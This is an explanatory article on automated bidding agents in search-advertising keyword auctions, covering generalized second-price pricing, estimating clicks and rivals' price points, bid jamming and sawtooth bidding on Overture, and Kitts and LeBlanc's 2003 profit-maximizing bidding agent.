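# Bidding agents in keyword advertising auctions: estimating hidden quantities and inferring rivals' prices

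## How a keyword auction works and what a bidder cannot see

In keyword advertising, search engines sell places for ads beside search results. A shop that sells running shoes picks search terms, or keywords, such as "trail shoes", writes a short ad and sets a bid, the most it will pay for a click. Each time someone searches for the term, the search engine runs a keyword auction among the advertisers that picked it to decide which ads appear and in what order. An ad's place in the list is its position, with position 1 at the top. Higher positions draw more clicks, so advertisers compete for them.

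A bid stands until the advertiser changes it, and it may enter thousands of auctions in a day. Cary, Das and colleagues observed in *Greedy Bidding Strategies for Keyword Auctions* (2007) that software usually makes these changes. Such a program, called a bidding agent, cannot see most of the numbers that determine whether its bids make money. Agents therefore estimate those numbers, and some vary their own bids to infer what their rivals are bidding.

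The advertiser pays when a searcher clicks its ad, but not for an impression, which is one showing of the ad to one searcher. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) describes paying per click as a middle ground. An advertiser would rather pay per conversion, which is a click that leads to a sale or another result it wants, while a search engine cares about its revenue per search.

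### The generalized second-price rule

Search engines set the price of a click with the generalized second-price auction, or GSP. In its simplest form the engine ranks ads by bid, and each advertiser pays, per click, the bid of the advertiser just below. Edelman and colleagues give a small case. Three advertisers bid $10, $4 and $2 for two positions, which bring 200 and 100 clicks an hour. The top advertiser pays $4 a click, or $800 an hour. The next pays $2 a click, or $200 an hour, and the lowest bidder gets no place and pays nothing. When nobody stands below the last ad, its owner pays a minimum that the engine has set, the reserve price. (Engines have typically added a cent to the next bid. The examples here leave it out.)

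Yahoo ranked ads this way in 2006. Google already weighted each bid by a score that reflected how likely searchers were to click the ad, and the weighted rule became the usual one. Varian (2009), in *Online Ad Auctions*, gives the reason: an engine earns the price per click times the number of clicks, so it wants its best places to go to the ads with the highest expected revenue. It ranks them by bid times predicted click rate, and each advertiser pays the least it could have bid and kept its place:

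cost per click = (bid of the next ad × its click rate) ÷ own click rate

Suppose one advertiser bids $2.00 and the engine expects 5% of searchers to click its ad, while a rival bids $3.00 with an expected click rate of 3%. The scores are 10 cents and 9 cents per showing, so the first advertiser gets the higher place despite bidding less. It pays 9 cents divided by 5%, or $1.80 per click. An ad with a lower expected click rate would have had to pay more per click for the same place.

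GSP is still the dominant format in search advertising and on shopping sites that sell ad space, according to *Designing Ad Auctions with Targeting Information* (2026). Google has added a good deal to the rule since Varian wrote, and some of the additions affect what a bidder can infer from a price.

### What the bidder does not know

An advertiser's profit on one keyword over a day comes to

searches × click rate at its position × (conversion rate × profit per sale − cost per click)

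Say 2,000 people search for the term in a day, 5% of them click the ad, 5% of those clicks end in a sale that earns $80, and a click costs $1.40. A click is then worth 5% of $80, or $4.00, and the day's profit from 100 clicks is 100 × ($4.00 − $1.40) = $260. The shop can be sure of only the $80 beforehand.

A bidder does not know the click volume, the number of clicks its ad would receive in a day at each position. It can count clicks at positions it has held, but not at those it has never tried. To estimate the missing numbers, Varian assumes that an ad's click rate is an ad effect multiplied by a position effect. If moving from position 4 to position 3 raises clicks by 20% on average, an ad with 100 clicks in position 4 should get 120 in position 3. This method requires knowing the position effects, and a search engine with records of many ads is much better placed to know them than a single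 bidder.

The shop also does not know its own click rate or conversion rate. Both are hidden parameters, meaning that they affect the auction's results but nobody reports them to the bidder. The shop sees some clicks and a few sales and has to estimate the rates from those.

The shop also does not know how many rivals it has or what they bid, so it cannot tell which position a given bid will win or what a click there will cost. Pardoe and Stone (2010), in *A Particle Filter for Bid Estimation in Ad Auctions with Periodic Ranking Observations*, treat the rivals' bids as central to the problem, since an advertiser that knew them could predict its position and its cost per click for any bid.

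In 2006 Yahoo ran an open auction, in which advertisers could look up their competitors' bids. Google's auction was sealed, though it published an estimated average position and cost for any bid on any keyword. Edelman and colleagues thought that advertisers could work out their rivals' standing from those estimates, or get fairly accurate figures by changing their own bids and watching the result. Four years later, Pardoe and Stone called the published estimates generally incomplete and out of date, and experiments with bids "time consuming and costly". Varian, who worked at both Google and Berkeley, wrote that experimentation was then the only way for an advertiser to learn how its bid related to its clicks and costs.

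### Three probes and a gap

A bidder can learn about its rivals' bids from a single result. In an unweighted auction, a bidder in position 4 knows that exactly three rivals bid more than it did, and its cost per click is the bid of the rival just below, to the cent. Where the engine weights bids, the bidder sees that rival's bid converted to the bidder's own scale, as with the $1.80 above, which corresponded to a bid of $3.00. This conversion doesn't matter in practice. As Pardoe and Stone note, an agent can estimate what it would itself need to bid to pass each rival, and that amount is the rival's price point.

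Suppose a sealed, unweighted auction has a minimum price of $0.10 and room for at least four ads. Three rivals bid $3.00, $1.40 and $1.20, and they do not change their bids. The bidder knows only the minimum price. It places three probe bids, which are meant mainly to learn about the auction.

The bidder starts at $1.00 and lands in position 4, paying $0.10 a click. Three rivals must therefore be bidding more than $1.00, and since $0.10 is the minimum price, none is bidding less. The bidder then raises its bid to $1.30 and moves up to position 3 at $1.20 a click, so one rival is bidding exactly $1.20 and the other two are bidding more than $1.30. A bid of $2.00 takes position 2 at $1.40 a click, so the second rival is bidding $1.40 and the third more than $2.00.

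Any bid between $1.40 and $3.00 would have bought the same position at the same price. A wide interval like this between two neighbouring rival bids is called a gap. The bidder knows that its gap runs from $1.40 to at least $2.00, but not where it ends. As long as the rivals don't change their bids, it can keep raising its own to look for the upper edge at no extra cost, because at $2.50 it still pays $1.40. To find the exact edge, it has to bid past it. A bid of $3.50 would take position 1 and reveal the last price point, at $3.00 for every click.

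Whether position 1 is worth having depends on how many clicks each position brings. Suppose a click is worth $4.00 to the bidder, as it was to the shoe shop, and the four positions bring the daily clicks below.

| Position | Cost per click | Clicks a day | Profit a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.00 | 200 | $200 |
| 2 | $1.40 | 100 | $260 |
| 3 | $1.20 | 60 | $168 |
| 4 | $0.10 | 30 | $117 |

Position 2 is the best place for the bidder, even though position 1 brings twice the clicks. Any amount between the bids directly above and below keeps the bidder in position 2, but the rival above pays whatever the bidder bids. A bidder that wants to hurt this rival can bid at the top of that range, a tactic known as bid jamming. The risk is that the rival may lower its own bid and leave the jammer in position 1, paying more than it wanted to.

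Cary and colleagues studied a compromise they call balanced bidding. The bidder chooses the bid at which it would earn the same profit by staying in its current position as by taking the next one up and paying its full bid. Here that means 200 × ($4.00 − b) = $260, so b is $2.70. If the rival above then lowers its bid to just under $2.70, the bidder moves to position 1 and is no worse off.

### Why real probing is harder

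The three probes worked because the example is simplified. Real rivals can change their bids at any time, so the $1.20 that the bidder found with one probe may be out of date by the next.

Reports also use averages that hide changes during the day. Advertisers see an average cost per click, which Google's *Average cost-per-click (Avg. CPC)* defines as total cost divided by the number of clicks. Suppose the bidder keeps its bid at $2.00 all day and at noon the rival at $1.40 cuts its bid to $1.00. The bidder stays in position 2, with the rival at $1.20 now just below it. If half the clicks came at $1.40 and half at $1.20, the report shows $1.30, which no rival bid. Average positions are misleading in the same way when the top rival reaches its daily spending limit and its ad stops appearing. Pardoe and Stone had to allow for this in the Trading Agent Competition's simulated ad auctions.

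Clicks are random too, and a bidder learns a price only when somebody clicks. An ad that 2% of searchers click has about a 13% chance of getting no clicks in 100 showings. Two clicks would be an ordinary result for a true rate of 1%, 2% or 4%. An ad with a low bid may not appear at all. If the page had only three positions, the bidder would have learned from the opening probe at $1.00 only that at least three rivals were above it. Statisticians call this a censored observation, one that gives only a bound.

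The probes also cost money, even at low bids. By the table above, a day spent at $3.50 to find the top rival's price point brings in $60 less than a day in position 2. A day at $1.00 brings in $143 less, although each click costs only ten cents, because the bidder gives up 70 clicks that would have earned a good profit.

Under Google's current rules, the price a bidder pays is even less directly tied to a rival's bid. Google ranks ads by a score called Ad Rank, which depends on the bid, the quality of the ad, the searcher's location and device, and other factors. According to Google's *About Ad Rank*, the score is recalculated at every search. The minimum is also no longer a known ten cents. According to Google's *Ad Rank thresholds*, Google sets it anew in each auction, and it varies with the ad, the position, the searcher and the topic.

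Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)* gives an example in which five ads have ranks of 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5, and an ad needs at least 40 to appear above the search results. The advertiser at 50 pays just enough to beat that threshold, so the rival's rank of 30 does not affect its price.

Google also says that two ads with similar ranks have a similar chance of winning a position, and that as the distance between their ranks grows, the higher one wins more often but may pay more per click. A higher bid may therefore raise the price even if it stays within the same gap between rivals' bids. In that case, the price depends on competitors further down the list as well as on the one just below.

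### A rival's bid and what a click is worth to it

A bidder who knew every rival's price point would still not know what a click is worth to each rival. Under GSP the price point and the value usually differ, because an advertiser can earn more by bidding below its value. Edelman and colleagues give an example with three advertisers, who value a click at $10, $4 and $2, and two positions, which bring 200 and 199 clicks an hour. If everyone bids their full value, the $10 advertiser comes first, pays $4 per click and earns $6 × 200 = $1,200 an hour. If it bids $3 instead, it comes second, pays $2 per click and earns $8 × 199 = $1,592. A competitor who took its $3 price point for its value would underestimate that value by $7.

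The difference is harder to measure in practice, since nobody outside the company sees what a click is worth to it. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, inferred this value from a week of data on nine accounts in one industry that changed their bids often on Microsoft's Bing. They assumed that advertisers learn well enough that no single fixed bid would have served them much better in hindsight. This assumption puts limits on the value. If a higher bid would have brought 100 more clicks for $150 more, a click was probably not worth much over $1.50, because otherwise the advertiser would have done better to bid higher. If a lower bid would have lost 50 clicks and saved $40, a click was probably worth at least about 80 cents.

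By this estimate, the bids averaged around 60% of value. The figure depends on the assumption about learning and on each value staying fixed for the week. Advertisers that adjust their bids several times an hour are also not typical. Varian, who could rerun Google's auctions with each advertiser's bid cut in half, found that value also exceeded price, with clicks worth 2 to 2.3 times what advertisers paid for them in total.

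An agent needs the rival's bid to work out today's position and price. The rival's value for a click matters for predicting later bids, because it limits how high the rival can profitably go if a competitor bids more. A rival bidding $3.00 can profitably go only slightly higher if it values a click at $3.10 and much higher if it values a click at $5.00, but the two cases look identical in the auction.

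In the Bing data, about 30% of the listings in each account fitted the assumption of good learning almost exactly. The errors in the rest varied widely, which Nekipelov and colleagues took as a sign that the advertisers were still learning how to bid on them. Some of the price points an agent finds may therefore be other agents' test bids.

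## Visible prices, gaps and bidding wars on Overture, 2002 to 2007

An agent bidding on Overture could look up its rivals' price points instead of using probe bids to find them. Overture sold the ads on Yahoo's search pages, and Yahoo bought the company in the second half of 2003. A public tool on Overture's website listed the current bids on any search term from highest to lowest. Advertisers still had to estimate clicks and conversions. They also had to guess their rivals' next bids, which was difficult because some rivals ran software that reacted to the same list.

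### Bidding by rule

In 2003 several companies, including GoToast, sold software that bid by rules. A GoToast customer could set a minimum and a maximum bid for a keyword and choose how the software bid between them. It could hold a given position during certain hours of the day, or stay a fixed number of places above a named competitor. It could move up whenever the extra cost was below a set amount, or look for a gap of at least a given width and settle there. Another rule, GapJammer, placed the bid one cent below the bid of the competitor above.

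None of these rules requires an estimate of what a click is worth. The software needs only the rivals' bids and the advertiser's limits, but an advertiser with a thousand keywords had to set limits for each one. If two advertisers each tell their software to stay above the other, their bids rise until one reaches its maximum.

The gap rules took advantage of a common pattern in the bid lists. Advertisers who kept outbidding each other by a cent formed tight clusters, separated by larger gaps in price. Suppose the bids on a term are $3.09, $1.43, $1.42 and $1.41. A newcomer who bids $1.44 takes position 2, three places above the $1.41 bidder, by bidding only three cents more. The table shows the outcome under the second-price rule for that bid and two others.

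| Newcomer's bid | Newcomer's position | Newcomer pays per click | The $3.09 bidder pays per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.44 | 2 | $1.43 | $1.44 |
| $3.08 | 2 | $1.43 | $3.08 |
| $3.10 | 1 | $3.09 | $1.43 |

The first two bids get the newcomer the same position at the same price, but they serve different purposes. Netconcepts' *Bid jamming and gap surfing* gives practitioners' names for the two tactics. Gap surfing means taking the cheap position. Any bid inside the gap will do, but the bottom is safest. If the top rival cuts its bid, a newcomer at $1.44 never pays more than $1.44, whereas one at $3.08 may end up in position 1, paying $3.07 a click. The drawback of the low bid is that anyone can take the position by bidding $1.45.

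A bid jammer has to bid at the top of the gap, since the aim is to make the rival pay more. Jamming can also benefit the jammer if the rival has little money to spend. Overture deducted the cost of each click from the advertiser's account, and when the account was empty the ad disappeared and those below it moved up (Search Engine Watch, 2002). With $50 in its account, the top rival in the example can afford 34 clicks at $1.44 but only 16 at $3.08. Once the rival's ad disappears, the jammer has position 1 and still pays $1.43 per click.

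For *Equilibrium Bids in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2008), Börgers, Cox and colleagues collected Overture's public bids for five search terms about every 15 minutes from February to May 2004. Neighbouring prices in the top ten positions were 20 cents apart on average, ranging from 14 cents for "outsourcing" to 31 cents for "refinance". These averages don't show how often large gaps arose, because a row of one-cent steps with a single large jump can have the same average as evenly spaced prices.

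### Sawtooth bidding under the first-price rule

Until at least the middle of 2003, Overture generally charged each advertiser its own bid. Jamming makes no sense under this first-price rule, because the rival at $3.09 already pays $3.09 and the jammer would have to pay $3.08. A gap means that the bidder above it is wasting money. The $3.09 bidder can cut its bid to $1.44 and keep the top position.

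Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, show why bids under this rule never settle. Suppose one advertiser values a click at 60 cents and another values it at 80 cents. If the first bids 60 cents, the second bids 61 and takes the top position. The first won't pay more than 60 cents, so it drops to the minimum of, say, 5 cents and keeps position 2 for much less. The second now needs only 6 cents to stay on top, so it cuts its bid too. At those prices the top position is worth competing for again, and the two outbid each other a penny at a time until the second is back at 61 cents.

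Software made these cycles faster. In *Auto bidding coming to Overture*, a June 2002 post on the WebmasterWorld forum, redzone (2002) quoted Overture's announcement of a feature that would ensure an advertiser never paid more than one cent above the next competitor's bid. The advertiser entered the most it would pay for a click. The autobidder raised the bid a cent at a time to reach the highest position possible within that limit, and lowered it whenever it could do so without losing a place.

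Edelman and Ostrovsky obtained from Yahoo the time and amount of every bid in 1,000 of Overture's top markets from June 15, 2002 to June 14, 2003. For one keyword, they plotted the top bids every 15 minutes over 14 hours of July 18, 2002. Two autobidders outbid each other by a cent at a time until the price reached one advertiser's maximum. That advertiser's autobidder then cut its bid to one cent above the third-place bid. The other autobidder dropped to one cent above that, and the climb began again. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this sawtooth pattern of slow rises and sudden drops on most keywords and for most of the year.

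The sawtooth hurts the advertiser who values the top position most, since it holds that position only about half the time. It may also reduce the search engine's revenue. In a simplified case with one position, the price climbs evenly from the minimum to the lower of the two advertisers' values. With the 60-cent and 80-cent advertisers, the price would average about 32 cents, whereas a second-price auction in which both bid their values would bring in 60 cents.

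Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated the loss on real keywords by comparing Overture's revenue with what it would have earned under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each advertiser for the value the others lose because of its presence. In theory, an advertiser's best strategy under VCG is to bid its true value. Their estimate used each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its value. They had no click data, so they borrowed an outside estimate in which the second position draws 77.7% as many clicks as the first and the tenth draws 7.8%.

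On keywords with at least ten bidders on average, VCG would have brought in 7% to 9% more than Overture earned, but across all keywords it would have brought in about a third less. Edelman and Ostrovsky regard the popular keywords as the relevant ones because the number of bidders was growing. They call their estimates lower bounds, since an advertiser's highest bid may be below its value. The underestimate is probably largest on keywords with few bidders, where an advertiser seldom has to bid near its value. Even so, the evidence that sawtooth bidding cost Overture money comes only from keywords with many bidders.

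### Cycles without the first-price rule

Zhang and Feng (2011), in *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising*, give reasons to doubt both autobidders and the first-price rule as causes of the sawtooth. They studied the full record of one Overture keyword for 2002, with 1,800 bid changes by 49 advertisers, and bids on one keyword from April to July 2009 at the Chinese search engine Baidu, which used a second-price rule. Their statistical model assigns each bid to a rising phase or a collapse and estimates how likely each is to follow the other.

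On the Overture keyword, about 94% of bids were in the rising phase. A typical rise lasted 17 bids, and the collapse that followed took one. On Baidu, a rise lasted about seven bids. At the median pace of bidding, a full cycle took about 29 hours on Overture and 8 hours on Baidu.

Zhang and Feng could not rule out that advertisers were using autobidders, but they found no regular spacing between bids, which software that checks a keyword at fixed intervals should produce. Their chart also shows the Overture cycles in January 2002, months before the company offered its own autobidder, although advertisers may have been using other software by then. Two keywords are too few to show how common cycles were, and the thousand markets that Edelman and Ostrovsky studied are much better evidence for the first-price period.

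For later years, Edelman and Ostrovsky had only the rankings. In March and April 2005, when both Google and Yahoo used second-price rules, they recorded the ads shown for ten search terms about every seven minutes. On both engines, the same ad typically stayed on top for only 14 minutes. For "mesothelioma" on Yahoo, two websites repeatedly swapped the top position, often within seven minutes. For "arthritis" on Google, one website held the top position for hours at a time, lost it, and regained it by the next check. Edelman and Ostrovsky suspect that a fast bidding robot was competing with a slower one or with a person, but they did not see the bids and could not exclude a technical cause. For some terms the top ad never changed, such as Travelocity's for "car rent" on Yahoo.

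Jamming is one explanation of how bidding cycles could persist under a second-price rule. In Zhang and Feng's model, two advertisers take turns bidding. When several bids are equally profitable, each prefers the one that costs its rival the most. They outbid each other until the one with the lower value per click gives up the top position and jams by bidding just below its rival, so that the top bidder pays nearly its full bid. If the top bidder's value per click is far above its rival's, it keeps the position at that price. If the two values are close, it does better to drop to the minimum bid, and the cycle starts again.

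### Measuring bid jamming

Overture had adopted the second-price rule by early 2004. After that, jamming cost nothing as long as the rival above kept its bid unchanged, and the public bid lists contained many pairs of bids one cent apart. Zhou and Lukose (2006), in *Vindictive Bidding in Keyword Auctions*, collected the top seven bids for 55 keywords related to "inkjet", a competitive market where the second price averaged $1.67. About 40% of neighbouring bids were equal or differed by one cent.

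Some of those pairs must be coincidence, since among dozens of bids below a dollar, some will sometimes be one cent apart by chance. Ganchev, Kulesza and colleagues tried to measure how many such pairs chance could explain in *Empirical Price Modeling for Sponsored Search*. They ran 36,900 queries through Overture's public tool between about November 28 and December 2, 2006, combining 450 basic terms such as "lawyer" with modifiers such as "Philadelphia". For each auction they fitted a curve in which prices fall exponentially from the top position down. They then generated artificial auctions in which every bidder draws its bid independently from that curve, so any one-cent differences arise by chance.

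The pattern is clearest in a smaller set of travel keywords. Among 377 auctions with at least 19 bids, the second and third bids were within a cent of each other in 92 and between one and two cents apart in only 24. Ganchev and colleagues therefore defined a jamming bid as one at most a cent below the next higher bid. They left out bids close to the minimum price, where bids cluster anyway.

In the main set, jamming bids were more common in the real auctions than in the artificial ones at almost every auction size below 27 bidders. Among bids over 40 cents, their share ranged from 3% for software terms to 27% for services that people can buy from anywhere, such as car insurance and mortgages. When Ganchev and colleagues deleted the jamming bids, the curve's average squared error fell from 0.029 to 0.019, compared with 0.010 for the artificial auctions. The deletion therefore removed about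 half of the difference in error between the real and artificial auctions, although a curve usually fits fewer points better.

The one-cent differences between neighbouring bids are good evidence that bidders were reacting to each other, but weaker evidence that they meant harm. Ganchev and colleagues point out that a bidder could produce the same difference by bidding just above the rival below, perhaps to avoid being jammed or to spare the rival above. They ran each query only once, so when a list showed bids of $1.43 and $1.42, they could not tell whether the upper bidder had just outbid the lower or the lower had just jammed the upper.

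### Whether the bids can settle

Zhou and Lukose argue that jamming eliminates most of the stable outcomes that economists had found in these auctions. A stable outcome, or equilibrium, is a set of bids from which no advertiser gains by changing its own bid while the others keep theirs. The bidders in their model put profit first, but raise a rival's cost whenever they can do so for free.

In their example, three advertisers each value a click at 30 cents, a fourth bidder stands at 10 cents, and the three positions bring clicks in the ratio 100 to 80 to 50. Without jamming, bids of 25, 19 and 17 cents would hold, as the three would earn $11.00, $10.40 and $10.00 and each would lose by moving. But the middle advertiser can raise its bid from 19 to 24 cents without paying more. That cuts the top advertiser's profit to $6.00, so it does better to drop its bid to 23 cents and take the middle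 position. It can then jam the new leader.

If all three advertisers jam, their bids can stop changing only when consecutive bids are one cent apart. The table shows the middle advertiser's choices in that case for different values of the lowest bid.

| Lowest of the three bids | Profit from staying in the middle | Profit from moving to the top | Profit from dropping to third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cents | $12.00 | $13.00 | $10.00 |
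| 17 cents | $10.40 | $11.00 | $10.00 |
| 18 cents | $9.60 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 20 cents | $8.00 | $8.00 | $10.00 |

The middle advertiser would rather move to the top than stay put while the lowest bid is below 20 cents, and would rather drop to third once that bid reaches 18 cents. Staying in the middle is therefore never its best choice, and no set of bids is an equilibrium. With different numbers, an equilibrium can exist. Zhou and Lukose give a second three-way example that has two, and prove that one always exists if only one pair of advertisers jam each other.

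Cary and colleagues conclude that bids can settle if everyone uses balanced bidding, the compromise from the $2.70 example in the previous section. Each advertiser assumes that the others will repeat their last bids and makes the balanced bid for whichever position is then most profitable. The bids can settle at only one set of values, where advertisers pay the same as under the VCG mechanism. In the three-way case above, the lower two bids would settle at 20 and 17.5 cents, close to where the example began.

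With two positions, the bidders always reach that point. With three or more, they can cycle if everyone updates at once. In one example, three advertisers with almost equal values all aim for the bottom position, then all aim for the top one, then for the bottom again. If one randomly chosen advertiser updates at a time, the bids eventually settle, and in simulations they did so quickly. Cary and colleagues also prove that bids settle even when everyone updates at once under a cautious version of the rule, in which no advertiser aims above its current position.

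The two results are compatible because they describe advertisers with different aims. Both assume a fixed group of bidders with unchanging values, and both ignore spending limits. They differ on where in a gap an advertiser bids once it has chosen its position. In Zhou and Lukose's model it bids at the very top, while Cary and colleagues have it bid only up to the point where being undercut would do it no harm. When Cary and colleagues simulated advertisers who jam as hard as they can without bidding above their own value, the bids seldom settled unless the top position drew far more clicks than the rest. The search engine's revenue was up to 20% above the VCG level.

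Overture's customers behaved somewhere between the two, and the jamming figures suggest that balanced bidding was far from universal. The 2004 bids also seem unsettled. In the five markets that Börgers and colleagues followed, somebody placed or changed a bid every 43 minutes on average. They tried to explain each advertiser's bids as the most profitable response to the others' bids, and allowed a click to be worth more in one position than in another. For most advertisers the explanation held only over fairly short periods, after which the researchers had to assume that the advertiser's values had changed for some unknown reason.

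Yahoo withdrew the public bid list shortly after Ganchev and colleagues took their snapshot in late 2006. Its advertisers then had to infer their rivals' price points, as advertisers on Google already did.

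## Kitts and LeBlanc's agent and its live test in 2003

The rules that GoToast and its competitors sold needed no estimate of what a click was worth, so an advertiser could follow them and still lose money. Brendan Kitts and Benjamin LeBlanc of iProspect, a search marketing company, built an agent that forecast the profit from each possible bid and used those forecasts to choose its bids. As far as they knew, it was the first such agent for keyword auctions. It could work in open auctions such as Overture's and in sealed ones such as Google's. In September 2003 it took over a small Overture campaign from a human.

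Some commercial software already had a feature that came closer to profit than the rules did. The advertiser named the revenue it wanted back for each dollar spent, and the software worked out the bid:

bid = average revenue per click ÷ target revenue per dollar

If a click brings in $4.00 on average and the advertiser wants $2 back for each dollar spent, the bid is $2.00. Kitts and LeBlanc objected that the formula doesn't help the advertiser choose the target. A target of $10 leads to a bid of 40 cents, which wins few clicks at a high margin. A target of $1.05 leads to a bid of $3.81, which wins plenty of clicks that earn almost nothing. The most profitable bid is somewhere in between. The formula also treats each keyword separately, so one keyword can meet its target while spending money that would have earned more on another.

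### The profit objective

The agent plans its bids for every keyword and every hour up to some horizon, such as the next 24 hours. It looks for the set of bids that makes this total as large as possible:

total profit = sum over all keywords k and hours t of [r(k) − b(k,t)] × c(k, t, p(k, t, b(k,t)))

Here b(k,t) is the bid on keyword k in hour t, p is the position that this bid wins, c is the number of clicks per hour in that position, and r(k) is the average revenue per click on the keyword. The agent chooses the bids but doesn't know r, c or p, so it has to estimate all three. It also needs the rivals' price points, but it can see only the current ones in an open auction and none in a sealed auction.

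The total cost, which is the sum of b × c over all keywords and hours, must stay within the budget, and each bid must stay between a minimum and a maximum that the agent derives from the advertiser's rules.

The formula assumes the agent pays its full bid for every click, although in a second-price auction it pays only the next bid down. To limit this error, the agent considers only the minimum price and bids one cent above each rival's price. When it bids one cent above a rival, it pays almost exactly its bid, so the error is tiny as long as its estimates of rivals' prices are accurate.

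Choosing one bid from a list for each keyword and hour is an integer programming problem, meaning an optimization in which the choices cannot be split. Without a budget, the agent could pick the best bid for each hour separately, but with a budget, money spent in one hour is unavailable in the others. Suppose the agent has one keyword, $8.00 to spend and two hours to plan. In the morning two rivals bid $3.00 and $1.40, and in the evening they bid $0.90 and $0.50. The minimum price is $0.10, a click is worth $4.00 at either time, and the three positions bring 8, 4 and 2 clicks an hour.

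| Hour | Bid | Position | Clicks | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | $3.01 | 1 | 8 | $24.08 | $7.92 |
| Morning | $1.41 | 2 | 4 | $5.64 | $10.36 |
| Morning | $0.10 | 3 | 2 | $0.20 | $7.80 |
| Evening | $0.91 | 1 | 8 | $7.28 | $24.72 |
| Evening | $0.51 | 2 | 4 | $2.04 | $13.96 |
| Evening | $0.10 | 3 | 2 | $0.20 | $7.80 |

With more money, the agent would bid $1.41 in the morning and $0.91 in the evening, at a total cost of $12.92. A bidder that planned one hour at a time would spend $5.64 in the morning, have only enough left for position 2 in the evening, and make a profit of $24.32. The agent plans both hours at once, so it bids the minimum in the morning and takes the top position in the evening, spending $7.48 for a profit of $32.52.

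Advertisers could still impose rules, which the agent converted into limits on its bids. If the rule was to hold position 2 for at most $1.00, the agent would stay there until the price passed a dollar and then drop to position 3. When rules conflicted, the price limit took priority. An advertiser that asked for one of the top three positions at no more than ten cents, when those positions cost over $5, would get a lower position. One client stopped bidding at weekends and from 9 pm to 7 am by setting the maximum to ten cents.

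### Estimating clicks

An agent that counts clicks separately for each keyword, hour and position has to pay for every observation. A single keyword with ten positions has 240 combinations of hour and position in a day. Kitts and LeBlanc reduced the number of observations they needed in two ways.

They assumed that clicks fall exponentially as an ad moves down the list:

clicks per hour = θ × e^(ω × position)

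The number θ sets the height of the curve, and ω, which should be negative, sets how fast it falls. If ω is −0.69, each step down the list halves the clicks, as in the table above. The agent needs to find only these two numbers for each keyword and hour, and data from a few positions are enough to fit them. The shape is plausible, judging by the click estimate that Edelman and Ostrovsky used for Overture. In that estimate, position 10 gets 7.8% of the top position's clicks, and it would get about 10% if clicks kept falling at the rate between positions 1 and 2.

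The agent also uses data from similar hours when it fits the model for a given hour. It chooses θ and ω by weighted least squares, minimizing the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed clicks, each multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is the product of three factors, one each for the separation in hours, days and weeks. Each factor has the form 1 ÷ (1 + e^x), where x rises with the separation, so the factor is near 1 for close matches and drops towards 0 for distant ones.

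Kitts and LeBlanc plotted the weights given to past observations in a forecast for 10:44 on a Tuesday morning. An observation from 9:44 that day had a weight of 0.9, one from 8:44 had 0.5, and one from 7:44 had only 0.08. An observation from the same time on Monday had 0.7, almost nine times the weight of the one from 7:44, and one from the same time on Sunday had 0.25. This weighting suits search traffic, which follows a daily rhythm, and gives the agent a different click curve for each time of day.

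### Estimating positions in a sealed auction

For sealed auctions Kitts and LeBlanc again used an exponential curve, this time from bid to position:

position = ψ × e^(ξ × bid)

The curve applies from the minimum price up to the bid at which it reaches position 1, and any higher bid also wins position 1. The agent fits ψ and ξ to its own past bids and positions. It weights each observation by m raised to the power of the observation's age in hours, where m is between 0 and 1, so older observations count less. With m at 0.99, a day-old observation counts 79% as much as a new one, and a week-old one counts 18% as much.

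Kitts and LeBlanc wrote that an agent could infer its competitors' hidden prices by trying different bids and observing the results. This is true of probing in general, but their position model doesn't infer those prices, because it uses a smooth curve for the relationship between bid and position, which in reality has a step at each rival's bid.

The earlier example, in which rivals bid $3.00, $1.40 and $1.20, shows how much information a fitted curve loses. Bids of $1.00, $1.30, $2.00 and $3.50 won positions 4, 3, 2 and 1. With equal weights, the best-fitting curve is roughly 8 × e^(−0.71 × bid). It comes within a fifth of a position at each of the four bids and reaches position 1 at $2.93, close to the true $3.00. It is less accurate between the tested bids. At $1.50 it predicts position 2.8, although that bid would win position 2. The curve does not show that a rival bid $1.40, or that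 every bid between $1.40 and $3.00 wins the same position.

The position model also ignores the cost per click, which gave the bidder in that example the exact price points.

An agent that relied on the smooth curve could still choose a good bid, even if its forecast was wrong. Suppose a click is worth $4.00 and the four positions bring 8, 4, 2 and 1 clicks an hour. If the agent combines the two curves and assumes it pays its full bid, as in the objective, its forecast profit is highest at a bid of about $2.50, where it expects a position of about 1.4, 6.3 clicks and a profit of $9.38. In the real auction, $2.50 wins position 2, where four clicks at $1.40 each earn a profit of $10.40. No other position would earn more.

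But the agent forecast spending of about $15.60 and spends only $5.60. On a tight budget, it would hold back $10 from other keywords for clicks that never arrive, at least until it replanned. The rival above also pays $2.50 a click, so the agent partly jams it as a side effect.

Kitts and LeBlanc showed one auction in which the fitted curve closely matched the true prices. Such a curve should fit well where bids are evenly spaced and poorly where they cluster, as they often did on Overture.

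### Forecasting prices and revenue

In an open auction, the agent could see which position any bid would win at that moment, so it had to forecast only later prices. For this, Kitts and LeBlanc used a small radial basis function network, a type of neural network, for each position. Each network compared a run of recent price changes at its position with a random sample of earlier runs and used the differences to predict how much the price would change by a given hour. If two advertisers had been outbidding each other for positions 5 and 6, the network would forecast a higher price from the series of increases.

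Sawtooth bidding would be hard for this method to forecast, because the network could predict the sudden drop only if its sample included earlier drops after similar climbs. Kitts and LeBlanc gave no error figures for the price forecasts.

Neither the curve nor the network accounts for rivals reacting to the agent. The plan assumes that the agent's bids don't affect future prices, but an autobidder that loses its place to the agent may well raise its bid within the hour.

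The agent estimates the revenue per click on a keyword as a weighted average over past clicks. Because sales are so rare, Kitts and LeBlanc did not estimate a separate figure for each hour or position, and assumed instead that a click is worth the same at every hour and in every position. A chi-square test, which checks whether a pattern in counts could easily be due to chance, found no evidence against this assumption.

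That is weak support, because rare sales also make real differences hard to detect. If 2% of clicks lead to a sale, 100 clicks in the evening and 100 in the morning will produce about two sales each, and a 3 to 1 split would be very little evidence of a real difference. A mistake here could be costly. If an evening click in the two-hour example were worth $2.00 instead of $4.00, the top position in the evening would earn $8.72, about a third of what the agent expected.

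### Degenerate models and exploration

The agent had to refit thousands of these models every hour, and some of them made no sense. For example, if a keyword happened to be popular in a week when the ad was low on the page, the fitted curve could show clicks rising as the ad moved down. There were too many models to check by hand, so the agent tested each one automatically.

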